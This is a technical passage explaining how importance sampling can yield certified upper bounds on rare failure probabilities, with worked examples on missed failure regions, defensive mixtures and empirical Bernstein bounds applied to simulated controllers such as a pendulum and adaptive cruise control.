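# Obtaining high-confidence upper bounds from importance-sampling failure estimates

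## What an upper bound on a failure probability must do

A failure probability is the chance that a system breaks a stated requirement in normal use. Engineers set limits on it for aircraft, vehicles and industrial controllers, and these limits are often so small that an ordinary test programme would probably never show a failure. Importance sampling estimates such small probabilities by running the system more often under conditions that seem likely to make it fail, then weighting each result to correct for that choice. A decision about safety usually requires an upper bound, which is stricter than an estimate because it is a number that the failure probability does not exceed, with a guaranteed level of confidence.

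A neural network can keep an inverted pendulum upright by reading its angle and speed at every time step and choosing a torque. A simulator then computes the next state, which the network reads in turn, forming a closed loop. Random disturbances push the pendulum at each step, and a run counts as a failure if the angle ever passes a fixed limit. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) simulated such a pendulum, with a rule-based controller in place of the network, in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. All 200 runs they plotted under ordinary disturbances stayed safe, although the pendulum could fail in either direction.

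*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) includes an example requirement that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The tester treats the system as a black box, supplying inputs and watching outputs without reasoning about the internals. Some testers only want to find one failure, which the survey calls falsification. One failure proves that the system can fail but doesn't show how often it does.

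Let x stand for everything random in one run, namely the starting state and the whole sequence of disturbances. The nominal distribution P describes how often each x occurs in normal use. The failure set F contains every x that makes the system fail, and the failure probability p is the probability of F under P. Write f(x) = 1 if x lies in F and f(x) = 0 otherwise. Nobody has a list of the x in F, but one run of the simulator gives f(x) for one x.

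### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling replaces P with a proposal distribution Q, which the tester chooses so that failures come up more often. For each x drawn from Q, the tester computes the importance weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), the ratio of the two probability densities. A condition that Q produces a thousand times as often as P gets a weight of 1/1000. The weighted failure Z equals w(x) if the run fails and zero if it passes, and the estimate of p is the average of Z over n runs. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly p:

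mean of Z under Q = ∫ f(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · Q(x) dx

= ∫ f(x) P(x) dx = p.

Q(x) cancels only where it is positive, so Q must give positive density to every x that makes the system fail and can occur under P. This requirement is called the support condition. If Q leaves out part of F, the average converges to the probability of the rest, which is always too low. A tester who does not know F can still satisfy the condition by making Q positive wherever P is positive, which Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls a "safe harbour". This choice ensures only that the estimate has the correct expected value. Q may still sample part of F so rarely that no run is likely to land there, and the data would not show that the region had been missed.

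For a system that runs over many time steps, the density of a whole trajectory depends on the simulator, the sensors and the controller. If the tester changes only the distribution of the disturbances, the terms for these components appear in both P(x) and Q(x) and cancel in the weight. Delecki and colleagues show that the weight is then the product, over all time steps, of each disturbance's density under normal use divided by its density under the proposal. The tester can therefore treat the controller as a black box. But because the factors multiply, even a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 13,800.

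The spread of the weights decides how well the method works. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · ( ∫ f(x) P(x)²/Q(x) dx − p² ) = (p/n) · (m − p),

where m is the average weight of the failures, taken in the proportions in which they occur in normal use. In ordinary testing every weight is 1, so m = 1 and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Now suppose that p is one in a million and that Q lands in F half the time, with failures in their natural proportions. Every failure then has a weight of two in a million, and 100 runs give p to within about 10% (one standard deviation). Ordinary testing needs about 100 million runs for the same precision.

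The formula also shows that the variance is zero when the proposal is Q(x) = f(x)P(x)/p, the distribution of conditions in normal use given that the system fails. Every run would then fail with weight p, so a single run would give p exactly. Owen calls this proposal "perfect, but unattainable". Drawing from it requires knowing where the failures lie, and computing its weights requires p, which the test is supposed to find. In practice, testers approximate it, often by learning Q from earlier runs.

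A poor approximation can be worse than ordinary testing, because Q(x) is in the denominator and the variance can even be infinite. In Owen's example, a software project has ten tasks of random length and fails if it takes more than 70 days, which happened in 2 of 10,000 ordinary runs. His first proposal made all ten tasks four times as long on average. In 10,000 runs, one run then carried 43% of the total weight, and together the runs were only as informative as about five equally weighted ones. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked far better. With 200,000 runs, it gave an estimate of 3.2×10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 3.6×10⁻⁷, and cut the variance by a factor of about 1,200 compared with ordinary sampling.

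### Estimates, approximate intervals and certified bounds

Owen's 3.2×10⁻⁵ is an unbiased point estimate. Unbiasedness means that estimates from many repetitions of the whole experiment would average to the true failure probability, but it does not by itself limit the error of any one estimate.

Adding 1.645 standard errors gives about 3.3×10⁻⁵, the upper end of a normal-approximation interval with a nominal confidence level of 95%. The calculation assumes that the average of Z is normally distributed and that the observed variance is close to the true one. If the variance is finite, both assumptions become accurate as n grows, but how large n must be depends on F. The approximation breaks down when no run fails, because every observed value of Z is then zero, which makes the standard error zero and shrinks the interval to the single point zero.

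A certified upper bound is a number U, computed from the n runs, that satisfies the following condition for every failure set F that the stated assumptions allow:

probability that U is at least p ≥ 1 − δ.

Here 1 − δ is the confidence level, for example 95%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) states its goal in this form. The probability is over the random draw of test conditions, so U varies from one test campaign to the next while the system, and therefore p, stays fixed. At 95% confidence, at most one campaign in twenty may produce a U below p. A 95% bound therefore does not mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below the number reported.

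The bound must hold for every failure set because the tester does not know F. A method that is right for typical failure sets but wrong for awkward ones offers no protection when F is awkward. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, apply the same standard to software that estimates probabilities by simulation. They call a method sound only if it reaches its stated confidence at every possible value of p, and they reject methods that reach it only on average. Always reporting U = 1 would also be sound, so the task is to make U small while keeping the method sound. The main way to do that is to make assumptions that exclude some failure sets, which is legitimate only if the tester has grounds for excluding them.

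Budde and colleagues showed how badly the normal approximation can fail. In their model, a run yields a reward of 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise nothing, so the true mean is 1. They repeatedly drew 500 runs and computed a nominal 95% interval. Only about 39% of the intervals contained the true mean, because about 61% of such samples contain no reward and give an interval that is the single point zero. An importance-sampling estimate has the same problem when a failure has a large weight and a small chance of being sampled. Budde and colleagues also explain that when outcomes have no known upper limit, no statistical method can guarantee its confidence level for every distribution.

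The error is common in practice. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of simulation-based checking tools and found that five of eight used a sound method for probabilities when the number of runs was fixed in advance. Only two of ten did when the tool determined when to stop. Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough breaks the guarantee even when the interval method is exact, because the analyses whose results happen to look most regular stop earliest. By default, UPPAAL, one of the surveyed tools, repeatedly applies an exact method in this way, according to its *Confidence Intervals* documentation.

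### The cost of a bound from ordinary runs

When the tester draws conditions from P itself, each run is a plain success or failure, and an exact bound has existed since the 1930s. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for k failures in n independent runs is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ. It equals the (1 − δ)-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to certify vendor-supplied black-box neural controllers, because normal approximations are least reliable near p = 0, where a safe system's failure probability should be.

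With no failures the formula becomes short enough to derive on the spot. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is about ln(1/δ)/n when n is large.

If p is above U = ln(1/δ)/n, the probability of seeing no failures in n tests is below δ, so the tester reports a false bound with probability less than δ. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is very close to 3, so the bound is about 3/n. Doctors have long used this rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication, and credited it to Hanley. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its probability of giving one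 is 0.57%.

A million runs without a failure give an upper bound on p of about 3×10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. A single failure in a million runs would raise the bound to about 4.7×10⁻⁶. With no failures, raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the bound by a factor of only 2.3. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence, however, takes about three billion runs without a failure, or 95 years on a single processor at one second per run.

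Even three billion runs may not confirm that the system meets the target. If the true p were exactly 10⁻⁹, they would produce no failures only 5% of the time. At a true p of 10⁻¹⁰ the chance rises to 74%, so the test is likely to succeed only if the system is considerably safer than the target. Estimating p takes even more runs. Owen puts the number needed for 10% relative precision at about 100/p ordinary runs, or 10¹¹ for a p of 10⁻⁹.

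Real systems have had to meet targets this small. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli give 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ as the historical requirement for life-critical systems on missions of one to ten hours. They calculated that a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the average wait would be 114 years.

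Importance sampling is meant to reduce the number of runs needed, but the Clopper–Pearson bound does not carry over to it. Dietrich and colleagues point out that weighted failures no longer take just two values, so formulas for counts do not apply. A series of runs from Q with no failures does bound the probability of failure under Q. But it does little to bound p unless the weights on unseen failures are limited, for example by a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the runs from P.

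### What every bound takes for granted

A certified bound applies only to the simulated system. If the simulated pendulum has less friction than the real one, a mathematically correct bound may still be wrong for the real pendulum. GS and colleagues address part of this problem by adding noise to the controller's observations and actions and computing a separate bound for each noise level, but these bounds also apply only to simulations.

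The nominal distribution P must also be correct. Testers build it from data or expert knowledge, as Corso and colleagues describe, but both are most limited for the extreme conditions that matter most. Suppose a system fails when a normally distributed disturbance exceeds six standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the tester believed, the failure probability is about 25 times higher. Running more simulations will not reveal this error, because every weight is calculated from the same mistaken P. Kaur states the equivalent requirement for language models, that test inputs must represent the inputs the model will receive in use.

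To compute the weights, the tester also needs the densities of P and Q at each sampled point, or at least their exact ratio. These are easy to get when a program draws disturbances from known formulas, but hard to get when P is available only as recorded examples.

Finally, the runs must be independent and come from the same distribution. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before every episode and draw a fresh starting state and fresh noise, so nothing carries over between runs. In importance sampling, repeatedly adjusting Q in response to earlier failures makes later runs depend on earlier ones. The simplest remedy is to use a first batch of runs to choose Q, then fix it and compute the bound only from new runs.

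## Two failure regions and a proposal that reaches only one

Importance sampling can miss most of a failure probability without any sign of trouble, even in a system with one random input. Suppose the input x follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) in ordinary use, and the system fails when x is at least 4 or at most −3.5. The right-hand region has probability 3.17×10⁻⁵ and the left-hand region 2.33×10⁻⁴. The failure probability p is therefore 2.64×10⁻⁴, and 88% of it lies in the left-hand region.

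The tester does not know this. Suppose an earlier search turned up a failure near x = 4, so the tester chooses a normal proposal Q with mean 4 and variance 1. Q has positive density everywhere, so it meets the support condition. The importance weight is

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x).

The weight is 3.4×10⁻⁴ at x = 4. It grows by a factor of about 55 each time x decreases by 1 and reaches 3.6×10⁹ at x = −3.5.

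| | x ≥ 4 | x ≤ −3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in normal use | 3.17×10⁻⁵ | 2.33×10⁻⁴ |
| Probability per draw from Q | 0.5 | 3.2×10⁻¹⁴ |
| Range of weights | at most 3.4×10⁻⁴ | at least 3.6×10⁹ |
| Average weight of a sampled failure | 6.3×10⁻⁵ | 7.3×10⁹ |

Of 100,000 runs, about 50,000 fail, almost certainly all of them on the right. The estimate is about 3.17×10⁻⁵ with an apparent standard error of 0.7%, so the upper end of a nominal 95% interval is about 3.2×10⁻⁵. The true p is about eight times larger, more than 1,000 apparent standard errors above the estimate.

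### Why the estimate is still unbiased

For each region, multiply the probability per draw from Q by the average weight of a sampled failure. The two products add up to the mean of the weighted failure Z:

0.5 × 6.3×10⁻⁵ + 3.2×10⁻¹⁴ × 7.3×10⁹ = 2.64×10⁻⁴.

This equals p, apart from rounding, but most of it comes from an event that occurs in about one in 300 million test campaigns of 100,000 runs each. In that campaign, a single run on the left adds at least 36,000 to the estimate, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. All the other campaigns give estimates about eight times too low, and the rare huge estimate brings the long-run average up to p.

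The variance can be worked out in the same way. The mean of Z² is the integral of w(x)P(x) over the failure set, which equals

e¹⁶ × (probability that a normal variable with mean −4 and variance 1 is at least 4 or at most −3.5).

The left-hand region contributes 6.1×10⁶ to this and the right-hand region 5.5×10⁻⁹. The true variance of Z is therefore about 6×10⁶, but the variance computed from the runs is about 5×10⁻⁹ because they contain only right-hand failures. With 100,000 runs, the standard error of the estimate appears to be 2.1×10⁻⁷ but is actually 7.8.

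Ordinary testing would have worked far better here. Out of 100,000 runs drawn from P, about 26 would fail, 23 of them on the left. With 26 failures, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at 95% confidence is 3.6×10⁻⁴, which is above p.

### Why the usual checks do not reveal the error

A second system that fails only when x is at least 4 would produce the same data as this one from the same 100,000 draws from Q, unless at least one of the draws fell below −3.5, which has a chance of about 3 in a billion. For the second system, however, the estimate is correct to within about 1%. The tester cannot determine from the data which system is under test, and the same difficulty limits any bound for a black-box system.

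The sample variance is small for both systems. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that this problem is general. If a tester keeps sampling until the estimated variance falls below some tolerance, they will probably stop by a number of runs that depends only on the tolerance, whatever P, Q and the failure set are. Accurate estimation can take arbitrarily many runs, so this rule must sometimes stop too early. The bound on the number of runs is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters as a proof of principle. They also gave a practical example with binomial distributions, in which the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for up to a million draws and misrepresented the actual error.

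Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative as the weighted ones. A common formula divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. It gives about 18,000 for the weighted failures, which looks excellent. The result is typically only about 25 when the formula includes the weights of all runs, even those that pass. That low number is a reason for caution, but it is equally low for the one-region system, whose estimate is accurate.

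Repeating the experiment does not help either. A thousand campaigns of 100,000 runs would almost certainly all agree to within a few percent, because the chance that any of them samples the left-hand region is about 3 in a million. A tester would need about 22 trillion draws from Q for a 50% chance of seeing at least one failure there.

The average weight over all runs is a more useful check. Its expected value is 1, since the probabilities under P add up to 1. In this example it usually comes out around 0.7, a sign that Q rarely samples conditions that are common in normal use. However, the weights do not depend on which runs fail, so their average does not indicate whether those conditions contain failures.

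An average weight close to 1 doesn't show that the estimate is accurate either. If the tester draws half the runs from the original Q and half from a copy of P in which values below −3.5 almost never occur, the average weight falls only 0.0002 short of 1. That is far less than its standard error of about 0.003 over 100,000 runs, so the check passes even though the estimate is an eighth of the true failure probability.

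Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed a different check, based on the largest weight's share of the total weight. The tester averages this share over repeated simulations and accepts the number of runs only if the average is small, for example below 0.01. In the Gaussian example the share is typically about a sixth, so the check would correctly reject Q, though it would also reject Q for the one-region system. They also gave a case in which the check fails. Q is uniform over a large number of points, and P puts just over half its probability on one of them. Until a draw hits that point, all the weights are equal and the check passes.

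### How many runs would be enough

A better question is how many runs a given Q needs for a given failure set. Chatterjee and Diaconis answered it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let P_F be the distribution of conditions in normal use given that the system fails. The divergence of Q from P_F is

D = average of log(P_F(x)/Q(x)) over failures x drawn from P_F.

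They proved that roughly e^D runs are necessary and sufficient for an estimate accurate relative to p, provided that the logarithm stays close to its average. For the one-region system, D is 1.5 and e^D is about 4. Adding the left-hand region raises D to 27.4 and e^D to about 8×10¹¹, even though P and Q are unchanged and the tester has never seen that region.

The theorem also implies that with a smaller sample of 100,000 runs, the estimate has at most a 24% chance of reaching half of p. The actual chance is about 3 in a billion. But a tester cannot use the theorem to decide when to stop, because calculating D requires knowing the failure set and p. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledged this limitation, so they looked for a separate check.

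In the two-region example, the logarithm is about −0.7 for a typical failure on the right and 31 for one on the left, so neither is close to the average of 27.4. After 8×10¹¹ runs, the chance of having sampled the left-hand region at all is still below 3%.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, closed this gap with an exact condition. They considered a sequence of problems in which p, the proposal and the number of runs can all change. The ratio of the estimate to p converges to 1 if and only if

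w(x)/(n·p) converges to 0

in probability, for a failure x drawn from P_F. Since one failure adds w(x)/n to the estimate, this means that almost any failure that could occur in normal use must add only a small fraction of p. In the Gaussian example, every failure on the left has a weight of at least 3.6×10⁹, so n must be far larger than 10¹³.

Beh and colleagues also proved that the expected number of failures in the sample can grow without limit while the estimate remains unreliable. The Gaussian example is a simple illustration, since all 50,000 failures come from the region that contains 12% of the probability.

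Beh and colleagues obtained much more encouraging results for a single failure region. They studied the case where P is a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions, the system fails beyond a flat boundary, and the proposal is a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the failures. As the boundary moves further out and p shrinks to zero, the estimate converges as long as the number of runs grows, however slowly. Ordinary testing needs many more than 1/p runs. The importance-sampling estimate has infinite variance even in this case, so infinite variance does not prove that an estimate is bad, just as a small sample variance does not prove that it is good. They left open whether the improvement extends to failure sets of other shapes.

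### Dominating points

Engineers have long known that a proposal should cover every important failure region. They describe the regions by their dominating points, roughly the most likely failure in each region. For a standard normal P, a set of points on the boundary of F is dominating if every failure x satisfies a·x ≥ |a|² for at least one point a in the set, and removing any point would break this condition. The inequality means that x lies in the half-space beyond a. The dominating points in the Gaussian example are 4 and −3.5. The second matters more because its density under P is 6.5 times higher.

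The standard method is to build Q as a mixture with one component for each dominating point. If half the runs come from a normal distribution with mean 4 and half from one with mean −3.5, 100,000 runs estimate p with a standard error of about 0.8%. This takes the same amount of computation as before, and the error estimated from the runs now matches the actual error.

In 1997 Paul Glasserman and Yashan Wang published counterexamples to the simpler practice of using only the most likely point. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes one of them. Each of m independent quantities is a normal variable with mean 1.5 and variance 1, minus an exponential variable with mean 1. The event occurs when their average is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. The probability of the upper region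 shrinks roughly like e^(−0.29m) and that of the lower region roughly like e^(−0.70m), so the upper region is much more likely.

The natural proposal multiplies the density of each quantity by an exponential factor that raises its mean to 1.5. Glasserman and Wang proved that the mean of Z² then goes to infinity as m grows, even though p goes to zero. Using a separate proposal for each region removes the problem.

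Bai and colleagues replied that this variance is often irrelevant in practice, because it comes from runs that land in the lower region with enormous weights, and a realistic test campaign will not contain any. They repeated the experiment with 10,000 samples and found that the one-point proposal performed about as well as the two-point method. It could do so because the region it missed held only 0.8% of the probability at m = 10 and 5×10⁻¹⁹ of it at m = 100.

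They turned the observation into a theorem. Divide F into a main part and a remainder. The relative error of the estimate goes to zero with high probability, as p does, under three conditions:

- The main part's share of p approaches 1.
- Q estimates the probability of the main part efficiently, which means that the number of runs needed grows more slowly than any power of 1/p.
- The number of runs multiplied by the probability that Q lands in the remainder approaches zero.

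For a broad class of problems with light-tailed distributions and finitely many dominating points, a proposal aimed at the single most significant point satisfies all three. If several points are equally significant, Q must include all of them.

The Gaussian example breaks only the condition on the main part's share. Q estimates the right-hand region very efficiently, and the expected number of runs that land in the left-hand region is only 3×10⁻⁹, so the runs contain no information about how large that region is. The tester needs some other reason to believe that the missed part is small, such as an optimization that provably finds the most likely failure.

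Even aiming at the likeliest failure may not be enough, because the theorem describes a limit. Bai and colleagues gave a cautionary example with failures above 4 and below −4.04 in standard units. A proposal with mean 4 targets the likeliest failure, but with 1,000 runs it almost certainly underestimates p by about 46% because it misses the lower region. If both thresholds move outward in the same proportion, the missed region's share of p eventually vanishes, but it falls to 1% only when p is around 10⁻¹⁰¹, far smaller than any engineering target.

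In another experiment by Bai and colleagues, a random walk of ten steps could cross a limit in either direction with equal probability. With 10,000 runs, a proposal aimed at one direction gave an estimate of 9.4×10⁻⁸, with a 95% margin of 0.6×10⁻⁸, while a proposal covering both gave 1.9×10⁻⁷. The one-sided estimate was about half the other at all six levels of rarity. Bai and colleagues consider this acceptable for finding the order of magnitude of p, but the one-sided estimate would be wrong as an upper bound at every level.

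They tolerate missed points mainly because finding all of them can be infeasible. In one test, they added random noise to the 784 pixels of an image of a handwritten digit and estimated how often a small neural network misread it. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and there may be many more. The estimates changed little when they used anywhere from 1 to 41 points, and agreed with ordinary sampling where that was practical.

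The confidence intervals were less reliable. Bai and colleagues used 10 billion ordinary runs at each noise level to approximate the true probability, then measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained it. At three of the four noise levels, intervals from the one-point proposal contained it only 87% to 89% of the time. With 100 points, coverage at those levels rose to between 93% and 95%.

### Proposals learned from failures

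Testers who cannot calculate the dominating points often learn Q from failures they have already seen. The cross-entropy method does this by repeatedly fitting Q to the weighted failures from the previous batch. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, used it to test models from reliability engineering and biochemistry. They warned that failures must be frequent under Q and must also occur in nearly the same proportions as in normal use. They noted that a proposal that produces just one failing path can lead to gross errors and too much confidence.

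Refitting the proposal can make a missed region harder to reach. In the Gaussian example, a normal distribution fitted to the weighted right-hand failures has a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The left-hand region is then about 36 standard deviations away, up from 7.5 before refitting.

For a well-trained neural controller, even the first failures are hard to find. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. One controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if the humanoid fell, and another drove a simulated car and failed if the car hit a wall. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid controller typically failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so its own failures were too rare to learn from.

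Uesato and colleagues addressed this by learning from earlier, weaker versions of the controller, which fail much more often and whose failures were already recorded during training. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability f(x) that a controller fails from starting condition x, which is a body pose for the humanoid or a track shape for the car. The network also takes the stage of training as an input, so it can make predictions for the final controller.

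They then used the predictor to build a proposal in a few steps:

1. Draw a starting condition x from P, which costs almost nothing.
2. Accept it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the controller from the accepted condition and record whether it fails.
4. Weight each failure by c/√f(x), where c is the average of √f over many draws from P.

The square root appears because an episode also contains randomness that the tester cannot control. If f is the true failure probability, this proposal has the lowest possible variance. If the starting condition alone decided the outcome, f would always be 0 or 1 and the proposal would be the perfect one that Owen describes. Only the relative values of f matter, since doubling f everywhere leaves the proposal unchanged.

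Finding one humanoid failure took a median of 33 episodes with the predictor and 110,000 with ordinary testing. Estimating the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The same precision for the car took 750 instead of 11,000. In a comparison of 50 humanoid controllers, ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36, while the new method selected a controller that was more than three times as reliable.

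The approach relies on weaker controllers failing in ways related to the final one. Suppose one in 100,000 poses always makes the final humanoid fall, but earlier versions handled these poses well and the predictor gives them f = 10⁻⁸. The procedure would accept such a pose once in 10,000 tries. If it accepts 1% of all poses, these failing poses would make up one in 10 million of the episodes it runs. A test of 15,000 episodes would have a 0.15% chance of including one. If the other failures had a total probability of 1 in 110,000, the estimate would usually miss about half of the true risk.

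Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor whose values are too low in some places will often lead to an underestimate. They say this may be uncommon because training on weaker controllers tends to make predictions too high, and because the humanoid predictor gives higher values to poses unlike its training data. They also suggest running ordinary tests in parallel and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

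They also argue that their results show good coverage of the possible failures, since badly undersampled failures would make the variance extremely large. This holds for the true variance, but the Gaussian example shows that the variance observed in the runs might not be large. The stronger evidence is that their estimates agreed with separate ordinary tests of 5 million episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. Such tests would be impossible for a much safer system or one that is expensive to run.

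Choosing only the starting condition is also too limited when disturbances arrive throughout a run. Delecki and colleagues designed their method for such systems, including ones with several kinds of failure. Their pendulum can fall either way, so a proposal that always pushed it to one side would reach only one kind of failure. Their proposal draws each disturbance from a normal distribution, using two small neural networks to calculate the mean and covariance from the current state. After training, it pushes the pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning, and the runs they plotted include failures on both sides.

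They trained the networks to minimize the divergence D from Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem. This objective heavily penalizes a proposal that gives low probability to any kind of failure. Calculating it exactly would require samples from the true distribution of failures, so the algorithm approximates them. It keeps a set of trajectories, generates new candidates from the current proposal, and replaces old trajectories with new ones that have higher weights. It also gives partial credit to runs that come close to failing, to guide the search before any failures appear.

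Partial credit helps when near misses lead gradually to a failure, as when a pendulum leans further and further. It helps little with a failure that has no near misses around it. Every candidate comes from the current proposal, so a kind of failure that the proposal never produces never enters the training set, and the penalty for missing it has no effect. A defensive mixture draws a fixed share of runs from P, so it doesn't rely on training alone.

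## Cruise control and a quadrotor: bounded weights and the empirical Bernstein bound

A tester can limit the importance weights without knowing where the failures lie. In a defensive mixture, a share α of the test runs comes from a surrogate distribution S, which targets the suspected failures, and the remaining 1 − α comes from the nominal distribution P. The proposal is

Q(x) = α·S(x) + (1 − α)·P(x).

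Since S(x) is never negative, Q(x) is at least (1 − α)·P(x), and therefore

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) ≤ 1/(1 − α).

Every weight is provably at most B = 1/(1 − α). If half the runs come from P, for example, no weight exceeds 2. The weight equals B wherever S is zero.

In the Gaussian example, failures on the left had weights of at least 3.6×10⁹ and practically never appeared. If half of the 100,000 draws came from P instead, about 12 of them would fail on the left, each with a weight of 2.

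For a system that runs over many time steps, the tester must choose between S and P only once per run, at the start. Choosing again at every step would multiply the limits together, so with α = 0.15 and 100 steps, the limit would rise from 1.18 to about 11 million.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommended these mixtures to protect against a badly chosen proposal. In one example, he used 40 draws to estimate the 1% chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326. A normal proposal centred on 2.326 gave a mean squared error 36 times smaller than ordinary sampling did. Taking 10% of the draws from P reduced this factor to 33, and taking 50% reduced it to 19. For the opposite event, which the proposal did not target, the 50% mixture had an error several hundred times smaller than the unmixed proposal. Hesterberg generally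 took between 10% and 50% of the draws from P, using larger shares for harder problems.

The weight limit also bounds how much a useless surrogate can increase the variance. Z² is never more than B·Z, so the mean of Z² is at most B·p. When p is small, the variance is therefore at most about B times that of ordinary testing.

Owen and Zhou found a stronger guarantee in 2000 by using the densities in the mixture as control variates, which are quantities with known means that the tester subtracts from the results to reduce noise. According to *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014), this bounds the variance relative to that of the best single proposal in the mixture, even though the tester does not know which one is best. These results concern the true variance, which the tester cannot observe, so a certified upper bound needs an inequality that uses only the observed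 runs and the weight limit.

### Learning where the failures lie

Dietrich and colleagues combined a defensive mixture with such an inequality to test sets of starting conditions. Engineers can often use a simplified model to compute a set of starting conditions from which a controlled system should meet its requirement, but some of these may lead to failure in a more realistic simulator. Here x is the starting condition, P is a distribution over the computed set, and p is the probability that an x drawn from P leads to failure.

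The method begins by searching for the failures with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested point from the results at tested points and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The model learns from results coded as 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, so a prediction near 0.5 marks the likely boundary between the two. To choose the next point to test, the algorithm usually minimizes

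|prediction − 0.5| − κ·(uncertainty),

where the constant κ controls how strongly it favours unexplored areas. This leads it to uncertain points near the boundary. Some of the time it picks a point at random instead, so that it doesn't keep searching around the first failures it finds.

When the search ends, the algorithm encloses the model's predicted failure region in a convex shape with flat faces. The surrogate S is the uniform distribution over this shape. Its density is one divided by the shape's volume, which makes the weights easy to compute. If the failures form separate clusters, the tester can enclose each cluster in its own shape.

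DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* presents the method to engineers as three stages: find, target and certify. DNV is a certification company, and one of its researchers co-wrote the paper. The find stage can go wrong without invalidating the certify stage. A shape that includes safe starting conditions wastes some runs. If the shape leaves out some failures, the runs from P can still reach them, and each failure reached this way counts with the full weight B.

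### From weighted failures to an upper bound

The inequality comes from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. It applies to n independent observations between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean ≤ sample mean + √(2·V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance. Statisticians call this an empirical Bernstein bound.

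The proof has two steps, each with a probability of at most δ/2 of being wrong. The first uses an older result, Bennett's inequality. It says that the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most

√(2·σ²·L/n) + L/(3n),

where σ² is the true variance and L = ln(2/δ). The tester does not know σ², so the second step bounds it. Maurer and Pontil proved that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by at most √(2L/(n − 1)). Putting this into Bennett's inequality adds roughly 2L/n, and 2 + 1/3 gives the factor 7/3.

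The second step deals with the problem in the Gaussian example, where the sample variance was tiny and the true variance enormous. When observations lie between 0 and 1, such a gap is very unlikely in a large sample, because an outcome too rare to appear in the sample cannot also be large enough to make the true variance enormous.

Weighted failures lie between 0 and B, so Dietrich and colleagues divided them by B, applied the inequality, and multiplied the result by B. This gives the certified upper bound

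U = Z̄ + √(2·V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·B·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where Z̄ is the average of the weighted failures and V is now their sample variance. The paper's statement of the theorem prints the last term under the square root, but the proof correctly places it outside. The printed version would give a bound of about 0.02 in the quadrotor experiment below, where the paper reports 0.0138.

For the Gaussian example with half the draws from P, the 95% confidence bound is about 6.2×10⁻⁴. This is above the true failure probability of 2.64×10⁻⁴, unlike the bound of 3.2×10⁻⁵ from the unprotected proposal. But 100,000 ordinary runs gave a bound of 3.6×10⁻⁴, so using a surrogate aimed at the smaller failure region produced a worse certified bound than using no surrogate.

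### The two experiments

In the first experiment by Dietrich and colleagues, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another and must brake to avoid hitting it. The researchers computed the set of supposedly safe starting conditions by assuming that the cars could brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is typical of hard braking. They then limited braking to 3 metres per second squared in the tests, to imitate an error in the simplified model. A run failed if the cars collided within 10 seconds. The starting conditions were uniformly distributed over the set, and the failures occupied a small region near its edge.

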